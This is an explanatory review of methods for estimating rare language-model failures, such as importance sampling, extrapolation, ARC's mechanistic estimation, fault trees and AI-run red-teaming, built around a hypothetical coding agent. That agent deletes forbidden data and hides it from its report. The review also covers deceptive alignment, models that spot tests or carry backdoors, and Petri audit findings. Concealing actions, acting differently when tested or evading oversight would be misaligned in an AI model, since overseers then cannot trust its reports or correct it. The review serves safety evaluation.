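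Yang and colleagues got round this problem by choosing events whose true rates they could calculate. Most of their 319 events were of the form "this word appears somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens". In each sample, they added up the probability that the model gave the word at each step until it first appeared. Every sample therefore contributes to the reference rate, even if the word never appears. For the rarest words, with rates of around one in a billion, the reference rates had standard errors of about one per cent.

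Their method, *iterative unalignment*, trains the proposal by changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, not the importance weights). One part of the training objective makes the event more likely. Another penalises the model for differing from the original model at each token, and this penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven. Training uses 38,400 sampled outputs per event.

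For very rare words, the method needed far fewer samples than direct sampling. With GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, and outputs of 50 tokens, it typically needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated trials. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. These figures are for events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. With the training of the proposal included, the method was still about 950 times more efficient. On the larger Gemma-2, with outputs of 10 tokens, it needed about 1,400 samples, not including training, compared with 135 million for direct sampling.

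For more common events, the training took more computing than it saved. One event required the words "the", "was" and "and" to appear in that order, which happened in GPT-2's output at a rate of 2.6 in 1,000. Estimating that rate by iterative unalignment took about 59 times as much computing as direct sampling. Events that needed three words in any order were harder still, because the proposal had to cover every ordering. The largest saving for those events was 11-fold.

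A developer could not train a proposal for the coding agent by rewarding deletions alone, because the untrained agent would almost never produce one. Yang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command. They suggest training the proposal to issue such commands whether or not it has the permissions. Many of the runs would not count as failures, which would waste samples but do little harm. A training signal that left out some kinds of failure would be much worse, because the proposal might never produce them.

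### How to score an estimate of something rare

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by factors of ten because a common alternative, the squared relative error, penalizes large overestimates far more than underestimates. An estimate of zero scores 1, an estimate ten times too high scores 81, and one a hundred times too high scores 9,801. Importance sampling can occasionally produce an enormous overestimate when a run has a huge weight. A method with this flaw may therefore seem very accurate over a hundred trials, until a much longer test of a million includes some of these overestimates.

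Their alternative, the *quantile log error*, measures the gap between estimate and truth in factors of ten, and takes the value that 95 per cent of trials stay within. Tenfold underestimates and overestimates count equally, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. With 128 samples per estimate, iterative unalignment scored about 1.2 on GPT-2's rarest words, so most estimates were within a factor of 15 of the truth.

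That accuracy could be enough for the coding agent's developer, depending on the estimate. An estimate of 2 in a billion, with a possible error of 15-fold, would not settle whether the agent meets its limit of 8.3 in a billion. An estimate of 2 in 10 million, with the same possible error, would show that it very probably does not. The measure excludes the worst 5 per cent of trials, and a developer with only one estimate cannot tell whether it came from one of those trials.

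### Methods that keep the original model

Physicists and chemists have long simulated rare events, such as a molecule changing shape, and some of their methods work without altering the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows one called *transition path sampling*. It cuts a complete text at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a scoring rule biased towards texts closer to the rare event. The method repeats these steps many thousands of times at several strengths of bias, then uses a statistical procedure to combine all the samples and remove the biases.

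Dorman and colleagues applied it to TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens, they estimated rates far below those they could reach by sampling the same number of tokens directly. Doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some of the extreme values by nearly their own size, so they trust those values only to the right order of magnitude.

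The samples also showed how the model reached these extremes. In one story, after a character called Trurururu appeared, the model repeated "ru" dozens of times. The readability formula treats long words as difficult, and the model gave such repetitive text a fairly high probability. Few people would have predicted that a storytelling model could become hard to read in this way.

Transition path sampling needs only the model's completions and can therefore be used on models whose weights are private. But it moves in small steps, so it may never get from one way of failing to another if the two have little text in common. Yang and colleagues tested it on their word events with somewhat more computing than they gave their own method. It worked for moderately rare words but found no examples of words with rates below about 1 in 100,000.

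*Splitting* methods divide the path to a failure into stages and measure how many of the runs that reach each stage pass it. If there are six stages and one in ten passes each, one run in a million passes them all. Six rates of one in ten are much easier to measure than a single rate of one in a million. Webb and colleagues used a version called adaptive multilevel splitting on image classifiers in 2019. This method needs a score that rises as a failure gets closer, which isn't always available for text.

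*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does something similar while the model is writing. Suppose the model has started 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and after a few tokens ten of them look as if they might turn toxic. The method copies those ten until there are 500, which share the original ten's 1% of the total weight. It thins the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining 99%. The unaltered model then continues all 1,000. If five answers in the first group end up toxic and none of the others do, each of the five counts for 1/50,000, and the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

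The method repeats this sorting at several points in each answer. The estimate is correct on average however badly the sorting works, but poor sorting makes it vary more from run to run. Liu and colleagues got their best results when they sorted answers by the model's internal activity at first, then by a toxicity score once there was enough text to judge.

In the main test, TinyStories-33M wrote a toxic story about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but sorting by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than not sorting. The average estimate over 40 trials came within about 4 per cent of the reference rate. That match is partly luck, because the reference rate is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million. Estimates from single trials varied by more than the rate being measured.

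Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples, and their estimates were off by 14 to 26 per cent. The rates in that test ranged from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 26, so it provides little evidence about rarer failures. Yang's group has so far come closest to the rates that matter for the coding agent, but the events it studied were much simpler than a deletion followed by a misleading report.

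### When the proposal misses a route

Suppose the estimate of 2 in 10 million comes from the altered coding agent deleting data by running careless clean-up scripts. Suppose also that the real agent is just as likely to delete data in another way, through an update that drops a table from the database, and that the altered agent almost never does this. The true rate is then 4 in 10 million, or four deletions a month, which is twice the estimate.

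Nothing in the sample would reveal the error. If the 100 failing runs have similar weights, the 95 per cent interval is about 1.6 to 2.4 in 10 million, so the developer would be confident in a wrong estimate. Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*. The proposal gives some failures too little probability, so they rarely appear in the sample, but they would have very large weights if they did.

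Importance sampling remains correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every kind of failure, but this guarantee is of little use here. Suppose the altered agent drops a table once in a billion runs. A sample of 1,000 runs would have about a one in a million chance of including such a run. If it did, that run would have a weight of about 200, and the estimate would jump to one deletion in every five runs. The average over millions of repeated samples would be right only because a few very high estimates would offset the many low ones.

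The *effective sample size*, the usual diagnostic for uneven weights, cannot detect the problem either. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For 100 equal weights it is 100. If one weight is a hundred times larger than each of the others, it falls to about four, which is a clear warning. But Yang and colleagues point out that it reflects only the failures that appeared in the sample. A proposal that samples only one route to failure may produce very even weights and so a high effective sample size.

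The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how large the error can be. They built proposals for stories above a certain toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The lower threshold also counted less toxic stories, which the proposals were not built to make more likely. At the lowest threshold, the estimates from Angell's method and another proposal-based method were about 60 per cent too low. Weighted ensemble sampling was off by only 1 to 14 per cent, because it had kept sampling from the original model.

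To look for missed routes, a developer can build a second proposal from different examples or by a different method. If one altered agent mostly runs bad clean-up scripts and the other mostly drops tables, each rarely samples the other's route. Drawing half the runs from each agent covers both routes, provided each run is weighted by p(x) divided by the average of its probabilities under the two proposals. Dorman and colleagues combine their biased samples on the same principle.

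The developer can also calculate p(x)/q(x) for failing runs found elsewhere, such as through red-teaming or customers' complaints, even if the proposal would almost never produce them. A weight far above 2 in a million would reveal the gap immediately. A third option is to test the procedure on a more common failure that direct sampling can measure. None of these checks can rule out a route to failure that every proposal and search has missed.

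### What counts as a failure

When there are thousands of long outputs, another language model, called a judge, usually decides whether each sampled run failed. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer warned that making fake passports is illegal and then offered general steps "for educational purposes". It scored 0.75, but another judge might have scored it lower.

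False alarms are a bigger problem for rare failures than for common ones. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless coding run in a million, it adds ten false deletions a month to the two real ones. In importance sampling, an ordinary harmless run has a weight of about one, because the altered agent produces it about as often as the real agent does. Wrongly flagging one such run among 1,000 would raise the estimate more than 5,000-fold. That run's weight would be about half a million times that of a real failure, so the developer would at least notice it and could read the run.

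Borderline runs are harder to catch. The altered agent might often delete a temporary copy of the data, and a judge might count this harmless act as the failure. If such runs made up half of those flagged and had similar weights, the true rate would be half the estimate. A judge can also miss real failures. If it misses 30 per cent of them, and those are typical, the estimate will be about 30 per cent too low. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful outputs that judges fail to recognise, and those missed failures would not be typical.

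The coding agent's developer has an easier task than most, because they can check database logs to see whether the agent deleted anything. Only the omission from the report needs a judge. The developer also has to decide what counts as an omission. If the agent writes that it "tidied up some old tables", readers would disagree about whether it disclosed the deletion. These choices can affect the estimate more than sampling error does. When Liu and colleagues lowered their toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, the true rate rose more than sixfold with no change in the model.

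### Which inputs the estimate covers

An importance sampling estimate applies only to the inputs it was computed for. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was about 1 in a million. For the rewording "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", it was 19 per cent.

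That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but large changes were common. Direct sampling on 100 requests confirmed the pattern. In 100 answers to each prompt, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer to 5 per cent of the original requests and to 31 per cent of their worst rewordings. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the risk is also low when another customer asks for the same thing in different words.

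To estimate how many deletions the coding agent will cause each month, the developer has to sample tasks as well as runs, matching the mix of tasks that customers set. If deletions can happen only in the 2 per cent of customer runs with access to a live database, an overall rate of 2 in 10 million means a rate of 1 in 100,000 among those runs. If the share with access grew to 10 per cent, deletions would rise from two a month to ten, even with the same agent.

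An agent that hides its failures can also make the estimate wrong. The developer calculates p(x) by giving the agent a particular input. If the agent recognises that input as a test and behaves well because of it, p(x) describes its behaviour in tests, and the weighted estimate will be wrong too. As a possible remedy, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in use. The failure would then need a very strict definition, because a model given enough strange inputs will do some harmful-looking things by accident. An importance sampler would still have to find an input that triggers the failure, and if it found none, its estimate would be zero.

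## Estimating a failure without producing an example

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless the altered model produces the failure at least once. Other methods extrapolate from measurements short of the failure, such as how close a model came to it. They can give an estimate above zero even when nobody has seen the failure, but only by assuming that a pattern continues beyond the data.

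### Forecasting from the worst test queries

One chatbot might refuse a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, and another 999,999 times in a million. A single test would probably give the same result for both. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query will produce the unwanted behaviour.

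The probability of causing the failure varies enormously from query to query, so a few queries often account for most of the risk. A query with a 1 in 100 chance of causing the failure adds as much risk as a million queries with a chance of 1 in 100 million each. A few hundred test queries will probably include none of the worst queries that customers will send, but they show how the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

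Jones and colleagues found that this rise is regular. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, −ln p follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. They estimate that proportion by plotting −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of n for the ten highest probabilities in the test set and fitting a straight line. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In this theory, the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues chose the one called Gumbel partly by analogy with how steadily language models improve during training, so the choice has to be justified by its results.

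Suppose a developer finds that −ln p is 10 for the worst of 100 queries and 8 for the worst of 1,000. The chances of getting the unwanted answer are then about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 3,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by 0.8, so it should be 6.4 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 5.1 for the worst of 100,000. For that last query, p would be about 0.6 per cent, and a user who sent it 200 times would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting the unwanted answer at least once.

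Small measurement errors can change the forecast substantially. If the second value had been 8.5 instead of 8, the forecast would be 0.2 per cent, and if it had been 7.5, 1.5 per cent. The worst query is also only part of the risk. If the same trend holds for the worst 1,000 of the 100,000 queries, sending each of them once would have about a one in six chance of producing at least one failure.

Most of the experiments tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. For each query, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared most of these forecasts with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

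A second group of experiments used 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under each prompt, and some of the options involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The baseline method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, instead of fitting a line to the ten worst scores. The table shows each method's average error in factors of ten, so 1 means a tenfold error and 2 means a hundredfold error.

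| Forecast | Line through the worst ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: highest probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that cause them | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The baseline does badly because typical queries provide little information about extreme ones. It also tends to err in the more dangerous direction, underestimating the worst query's probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the other method. The other method's average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still about fiftyfold. Since 72 per cent of its forecasts came within a factor of ten, that average must include some very large errors.

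Jones and colleagues also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. However, that test needed failures common enough to appear among the 100 to 500 answers sampled per query.

The forecasts depend on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues tested them only for increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries. If each of the coding agent developer's 20,000 test runs used a different task, a month of customer runs would be a 500-fold increase, which is within that range, but a year's would be a 6,000-fold increase. The developer would also need to know how likely the agent is to delete forbidden data in each task. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure such probabilities with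 less computation.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A developer can also extrapolate from a model that fails often to one that rarely does. Pernice and Aranguri do this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), using the small open model Qwen 3 4B and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Before choosing each token, they blend the two models' logits in a proportion α, where 0 gives the unsafe copy and 1 gives the original.

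As α increases, the blended model complies with harmful requests less often. Once its compliance rate is below 50 per cent, the logarithm of that rate falls roughly linearly with α. Pernice and Aranguri start near the original model and move towards the unsafe copy in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until the blend complies at least half the time. They then work back towards the original, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stop when a step produces no compliance. Finally, they extend the line to α = 1, the original model.

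Suppose the coding agent's developer mixes the agent with an unsafe copy in this way. The blend deletes forbidden data in 20 per cent of runs at α = 0.4 and in 2 per cent at α = 0.5. If the rate keeps falling tenfold with each step of 0.1, it will be 2 in 10 million for the real agent, at α = 1. But if the second measurement had been 3 per cent, the estimate would be about 2.3 in a million, roughly eleven times as high. With 100 runs per step, the developer could easily see three deletions by chance when the true rate is 2 per cent.

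Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused in all 100 attempts. The method had to identify which of these requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it beat importance sampling.

That test measures ranking, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. The 30-fold saving therefore doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are. The comparison with importance sampling isn't decisive either, because Pernice and Aranguri used the unsafe copy itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues did.

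Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge two limitations. The method needs a second model in which the failure is common, and the straight-line relationship is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. Extrapolation avoids importance sampling's very uneven weights, but it therefore has no weights to correct the estimate if the relationship is not linear.

### Recombining a model's internal activity

Wu and Hilton tested two methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity, and both did worse than importance sampling. The simpler one, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit for each input. The model outputs the target when this gap reaches zero. The method assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve, so if they averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it would estimate that the gap reaches zero on about 3 in 10 million inputs.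 Wu and Hilton found that this method was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Hilton (2025) explains in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the work, that a bell curve fitted to ordinary inputs described the extremes poorly.

Their better method is *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD). Just before the models in these tests calculate their logits, their internal state is a list of 512 numbers. QLD works as follows:

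1. Run n random inputs through the model and record the state for each.
2. Choose a direction in which a relatively small change makes the model output the target.
3. Split each state into a part *a* that lies along this direction and a part *b* that contains everything else, in such a way that *a* and *b* are uncorrelated.
4. Pair every *a* with every *b*, which gives n² synthetic states.
5. Calculate the share of these that would make the model output the target.

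With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion synthetic states. A sorting procedure counts the successful pairs without checking each one, so the computation required grows only slightly faster than n.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when *a* and *b* are both unusual, and each is unusual in one input in 10,000. On average, about 6.5 of the 65,536 inputs will have an unusual *a*, and about 6.5 will have an unusual *b*, but the chance that any input has both is less than 0.1 per cent. Pairing every *a* with every *b* produces about 43 successes among the 4.3 billion synthetic states, which gives an estimated probability of 1 in 100 million.

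The estimate is right only if *a* and *b* are independent, but QLD's split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still rarely be extreme together, in which case QLD creates combinations that the model would seldom produce. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that QLD mostly overestimates, with the largest overestimates for the rarest events.

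Their own method applies splitting to the model's internal states, moving them in stages from typical states towards ones that produce the target. It relies on a fitted model of what typical states look like, although it doesn't recombine parts of real states. By default, the fitted model also treats the state's coordinates as independent after a transformation that removes their correlations. The estimates were less biased than QLD's, but their errors varied more from one target to another.

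Which method did better depended on how errors were scored. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, using the Itakura–Saito loss, QLD did better. They suggest that QLD might therefore be the better choice for a cautious audit of catastrophic risks. However, QLD's bias is a poor substitute for a deliberate safety margin, because a developer who doesn't know the true rates can't tell how large the bias is, or whether QLD would still overestimate the rates for a different model.

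### The case for estimates that need no failing input

Wu and Hilton wanted methods that could estimate a failure's probability without an example, because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling, which relies on finding such inputs, would almost certainly estimate the string's probability as zero. But anyone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

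Safety researchers worry about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. In his talk, Hilton imagines a model that checks every input for clues about the current year and misbehaves only if it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other details that didn't fit, such as a named president who was unlikely to be in office by then.

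Hilton suggests building the wide distribution of inputs he and Wu had proposed by randomising the details that testers can't get right, such as the president's name. With enough randomisation, the distribution would include some articles convincing enough to make the model misbehave, though these might be far too rare for anyone to sample. But suppose the model has three neurons that each respond to one clue, and it misbehaves when all three are active. An estimator that examined the model's internals could detect this structure and calculate how often the neurons would be active together, without finding an article that activates all three.

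*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives the arithmetic for a similar case. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 1 in 10¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring each condition separately would take about three million in total.

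Even a rough estimate of how likely a model is to act catastrophically might be enough to tell a deceptive model from a well-behaved one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a well-behaved model would hardly ever carry out something as complicated as a catastrophic plan by accident. A deceptive model would do so whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity.

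This argument assumes that the test distribution includes the trigger and that some automatic detector can recognise a catastrophe. ARC admits that either assumption could fail. A deceptive model might wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the testers can't solve, or might choose harmful actions that the detector can't recognise. In the first case, ARC hopes to include the model's knowledge of its future inputs in the estimate, but ARC has no working method for this.

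### The matching sampling principle

ARC's research is now based on a conjecture it calls the *matching sampling principle*. As Hilton puts it, if random sampling can estimate a quantity, there should be a "mechanistic" algorithm that estimates it at least as well. A mechanistic algorithm works from the model's structure and doesn't rely on unchecked cases resembling checked ones.

Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the first 100 inputs tried all give 1. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs but still estimate 0 for all the others, until there was a structural reason to change that estimate. This makes sense for a model that may have learned to behave well on exactly the inputs that people check, though it seems a perverse way to predict ordinary behaviour.

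The principle also requires the mechanistic estimator to be at least as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time, up to a constant factor. With N random samples, the expected squared error of the average is the variance of the output divided by N. The intuition is that an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to choose what to check better than random sampling can. ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some networks have no structure to exploit, but it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

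The estimator may need help to find that structure. For example, a model may have a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes it behave differently, and finding one by inspection may be infeasible. ARC therefore lets the estimator use advice that describes the network's structure and is no longer than roughly the size of the network. In an early version of the principle, the advice could just contain the answer. The current version prevents this by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so a single stored answer doesn't help.

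ARC proposes getting useful advice from a second algorithm that would monitor the network's training and record structure as it forms, using about as much compute as the training itself. People might be unable to understand the result, which could be as large and complicated as the network.

### Progress on random networks

The clearest progress so far is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with random weights and random inputs. Its method estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts with a statistical summary of the inputs, including averages and how pairs of values vary together, then uses the weights to calculate a similar summary for each layer in turn. Including the joint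 behaviour of three or four values at a time makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. Wu and colleagues also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, they kept the error below 30 per cent for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Direct sampling with the same amount of computing would nearly always have found no such events.

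The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again with wider layers. Wu and colleagues have guarantees only for random networks. They list trained networks and real input data among the open problems, and a language model involves both.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer's personal account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes several obstacles. ARC still has no clear definition of "mechanistic". It doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure that someone points out, and Winer writes that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". It has also spent very little time on real data, such as the requests people send to chatbots. Another obstacle comes from cryptography,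 since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, nobody could analyse them afterwards, which is why ARC wants to watch the training.

Summarising a network one layer at a time can also produce badly wrong estimates. ARC's 2024 article describes a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input in one layer, calculates it again in the next, and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that keeps only a summary of each layer loses the connection between the two calculations, treats them as separate coin flips and estimates a 50 per cent chance of a match. ARC also says that no efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every possible network, since the general problem is at least NP-hard,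 meaning that nobody knows a fast way to solve it. It hopes to do well enough on models produced by training.

Developers can't yet use this work to estimate how likely the coding agent's deletions are. The forecasts from test queries and from mixed models are much closer to practical use, but they rely on trends holding all the way to the failure, which nobody can check.

### When extrapolation breaks

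Extrapolating from a trend can fail when the behaviour starts only above a threshold. Suppose the coding agent starts clearing space only when a server's disk is more than 95 per cent full, and then deletes data it is forbidden to delete. Tests on disks that are 50, 60 and 70 per cent full would show no such deletions, so extrapolating from them would give a rate of zero for full disks, however many tests the developer ran.

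One way of failing can also hide a second, as when the importance sampler missed the dropped tables. In the mixed-model example, suppose the agent drops tables at a rate of 2 in 10 million whatever the mixture, while other deletions become ten times rarer with each step. At α = 0.6, only about one deletion in 10,000 would be a dropped table, so the developer would almost certainly never see one. In the real agent, however, dropped tables would make up half of all deletions.

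The developer can look for a bend in the trend by holding back some of the data. It could fit the line without the measurement closest to the real agent, then check whether the line predicts that measurement. With test queries, it could use the first 100 to forecast the worst of 1,000, and check that forecast before forecasting the worst of 100,000. Either check could reveal a bend within the measured range, but not one beyond it.

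If a trigger is missing from the test data, the data contain no trend that would reveal it. In the earlier chatbot example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was a 0.6 per cent chance of failure. Suppose that one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always causes the failure, and that nothing similar has any effect. A test set of 1,000 queries would have a 2 per cent chance of including the phrase. If it didn't include the phrase, the ten highest probabilities could still fit the line perfectly. Yet 100,000 real queries would have an 86 per cent chance of including the phrase at least once, and the worst query would then fail every time. A larger random sample might include the phrase, but someone would have to think of it to test for it deliberately.

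## Listing the ways a system could fail

Nobody can test the coding agent on a nearly full disk until someone thinks of that situation. Safety engineers have systematic methods for coming up with such ideas, and AI developers have borrowed several of them. These methods produce a list of scenarios, each describing how ordinary use could lead to the harm. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, go through eight such scenarios. Estimating how likely each scenario is comes later, and a scenario missing from the list gets no estimate of its own.

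### Working backwards, forwards and around the loop

A *fault tree* starts from the harm. The analyst writes it at the top, asks what could directly cause it, then asks the same question about each cause, and stops at causes simple enough to test or prevent. Some branches join at an "or", where any one cause is enough, and others at an "and", where all of them have to occur together. For the coding agent, a short tree might look like this:

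- The agent deletes forbidden live data and its report omits the deletion. This needs all of the following:
  - The agent has permission to delete live data.
  - It deletes some, through any one of these:
    - a clean-up script that covers too many folders
    - a software update that drops a table
    - mistaking the live database for a test copy
    - clearing space on a nearly full disk
  - Its report leaves this out, for any one of these reasons:
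    - the agent never noticed
    - it noticed but thought the deletion too minor to mention
    - it concealed the deletion

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of causes that is just enough to produce the harm. This tree has twelve, because any of the four ways to delete data can combine with any of the three reasons for leaving the deletion out of the report. All twelve require the permission, so removing it would block them all. Automatically adding the database's own log to each report would also block all twelve, whatever the agent's reason for omitting the deletion. The developer can work this out without estimating any probabilities.

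*Failure modes and effects analysis* works in the other direction. The analyst lists the system's parts, asks how each could fail, and follows the effects forward. Suppose one of the agent's tools lists the available databases and marks each as live or test. If the labels are out of date, the agent could wipe a live database that is marked as test. This method can reveal harms that nobody thought to put at the top of a tree, but it usually considers one fault at a time, so it tends to miss combinations of faults. It also suits the software around a language model better than the model itself, which has no separate parts designed for known jobs.

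Engineers have disagreed about how much to rely on each method. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency chose failure modes analysis and other qualitative methods, and its use of fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment began to grow only after the Challenger accident. The nuclear industry had turned to probabilistic assessment earlier, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and its American regulator published a fault tree handbook in 1981.

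Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to anticipate such accidents. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. For example, the customer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the database, and the database sends back messages. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, not give it, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or too late. Deleting an old copy of the data, for instance, is dangerous until the new copy is complete.

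The analyst then works out why a controller might take the unsafe action. Suppose a customer tells the agent not to touch the database called "orders", and a colleague later renames it "orders_old". The agent checks its list of forbidden names, finds no match, and deletes the database to save space. The list, the check and the delete command all worked, but the agent's information about the system was out of date and nobody was responsible for updating it.

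### Red-teaming by people and by AI agents

Desk analysis depends on what the analysts can imagine. In *red-teaming*, a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail, testers also get ideas from the system's responses. A tester might ask the coding agent to tidy a crowded server, see it delete some old logs, and wonder whether it would also delete old backups.

Red-teamers can also play people who want to do harm. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which teams of researchers posed as hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have settled on a deadlier weapon, or found other ways to cause mass harm with a model. The exercise is evidence about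 the approaches those teams tried in the time they had.

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the work to AI models. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a "seed", a short instruction in plain language. For the coding agent, a seed might be "Find out whether the agent deletes protected data when it runs out of disk space." To create that situation, a model called the auditor writes the agent's standing instructions, invents its tools and plays the customer. No real data is at risk, because the auditor also makes up the computer's reply to each command, for example that the disk is 97 per cent full. If the agent behaves well, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and people read the transcripts with the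 most worrying scores.

Anthropic first ran Petri with 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models tried to report their simulated employers for wrongdoing. The researchers investigated and found that models sometimes did this even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. An analyst drawing a fault tree could easily have left this failure out.

Auditing agents widen the search around each seed, but a person or another model still has to supply the seeds. A model that writes seeds may have the same blind spots as the model being tested, particularly if one company trained both. The audits are also simulated, and Ahlqvist and colleagues found that models seldom mistake audits of this kind for real use. A scenario may therefore still belong on the list even if the auditor tried it and found no failure.

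### The pre-mortem

The people who built a system often know about weaknesses that they haven't mentioned. A *pre-mortem* is an exercise for drawing these out, in which a team assumes the failure has happened and explains how. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives the procedure:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, working alone. They include reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
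4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They continue until all the reasons are on record.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The coding agent's developer could ask its staff to imagine that, a year after release, the agent has wiped a customer's order records without mentioning it in its report. One engineer might write that customers switched off the permission requests because they found them so annoying. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had kept silent through a long planning meeting for military software pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The programmers had a much faster version that they had been reluctant to mention.

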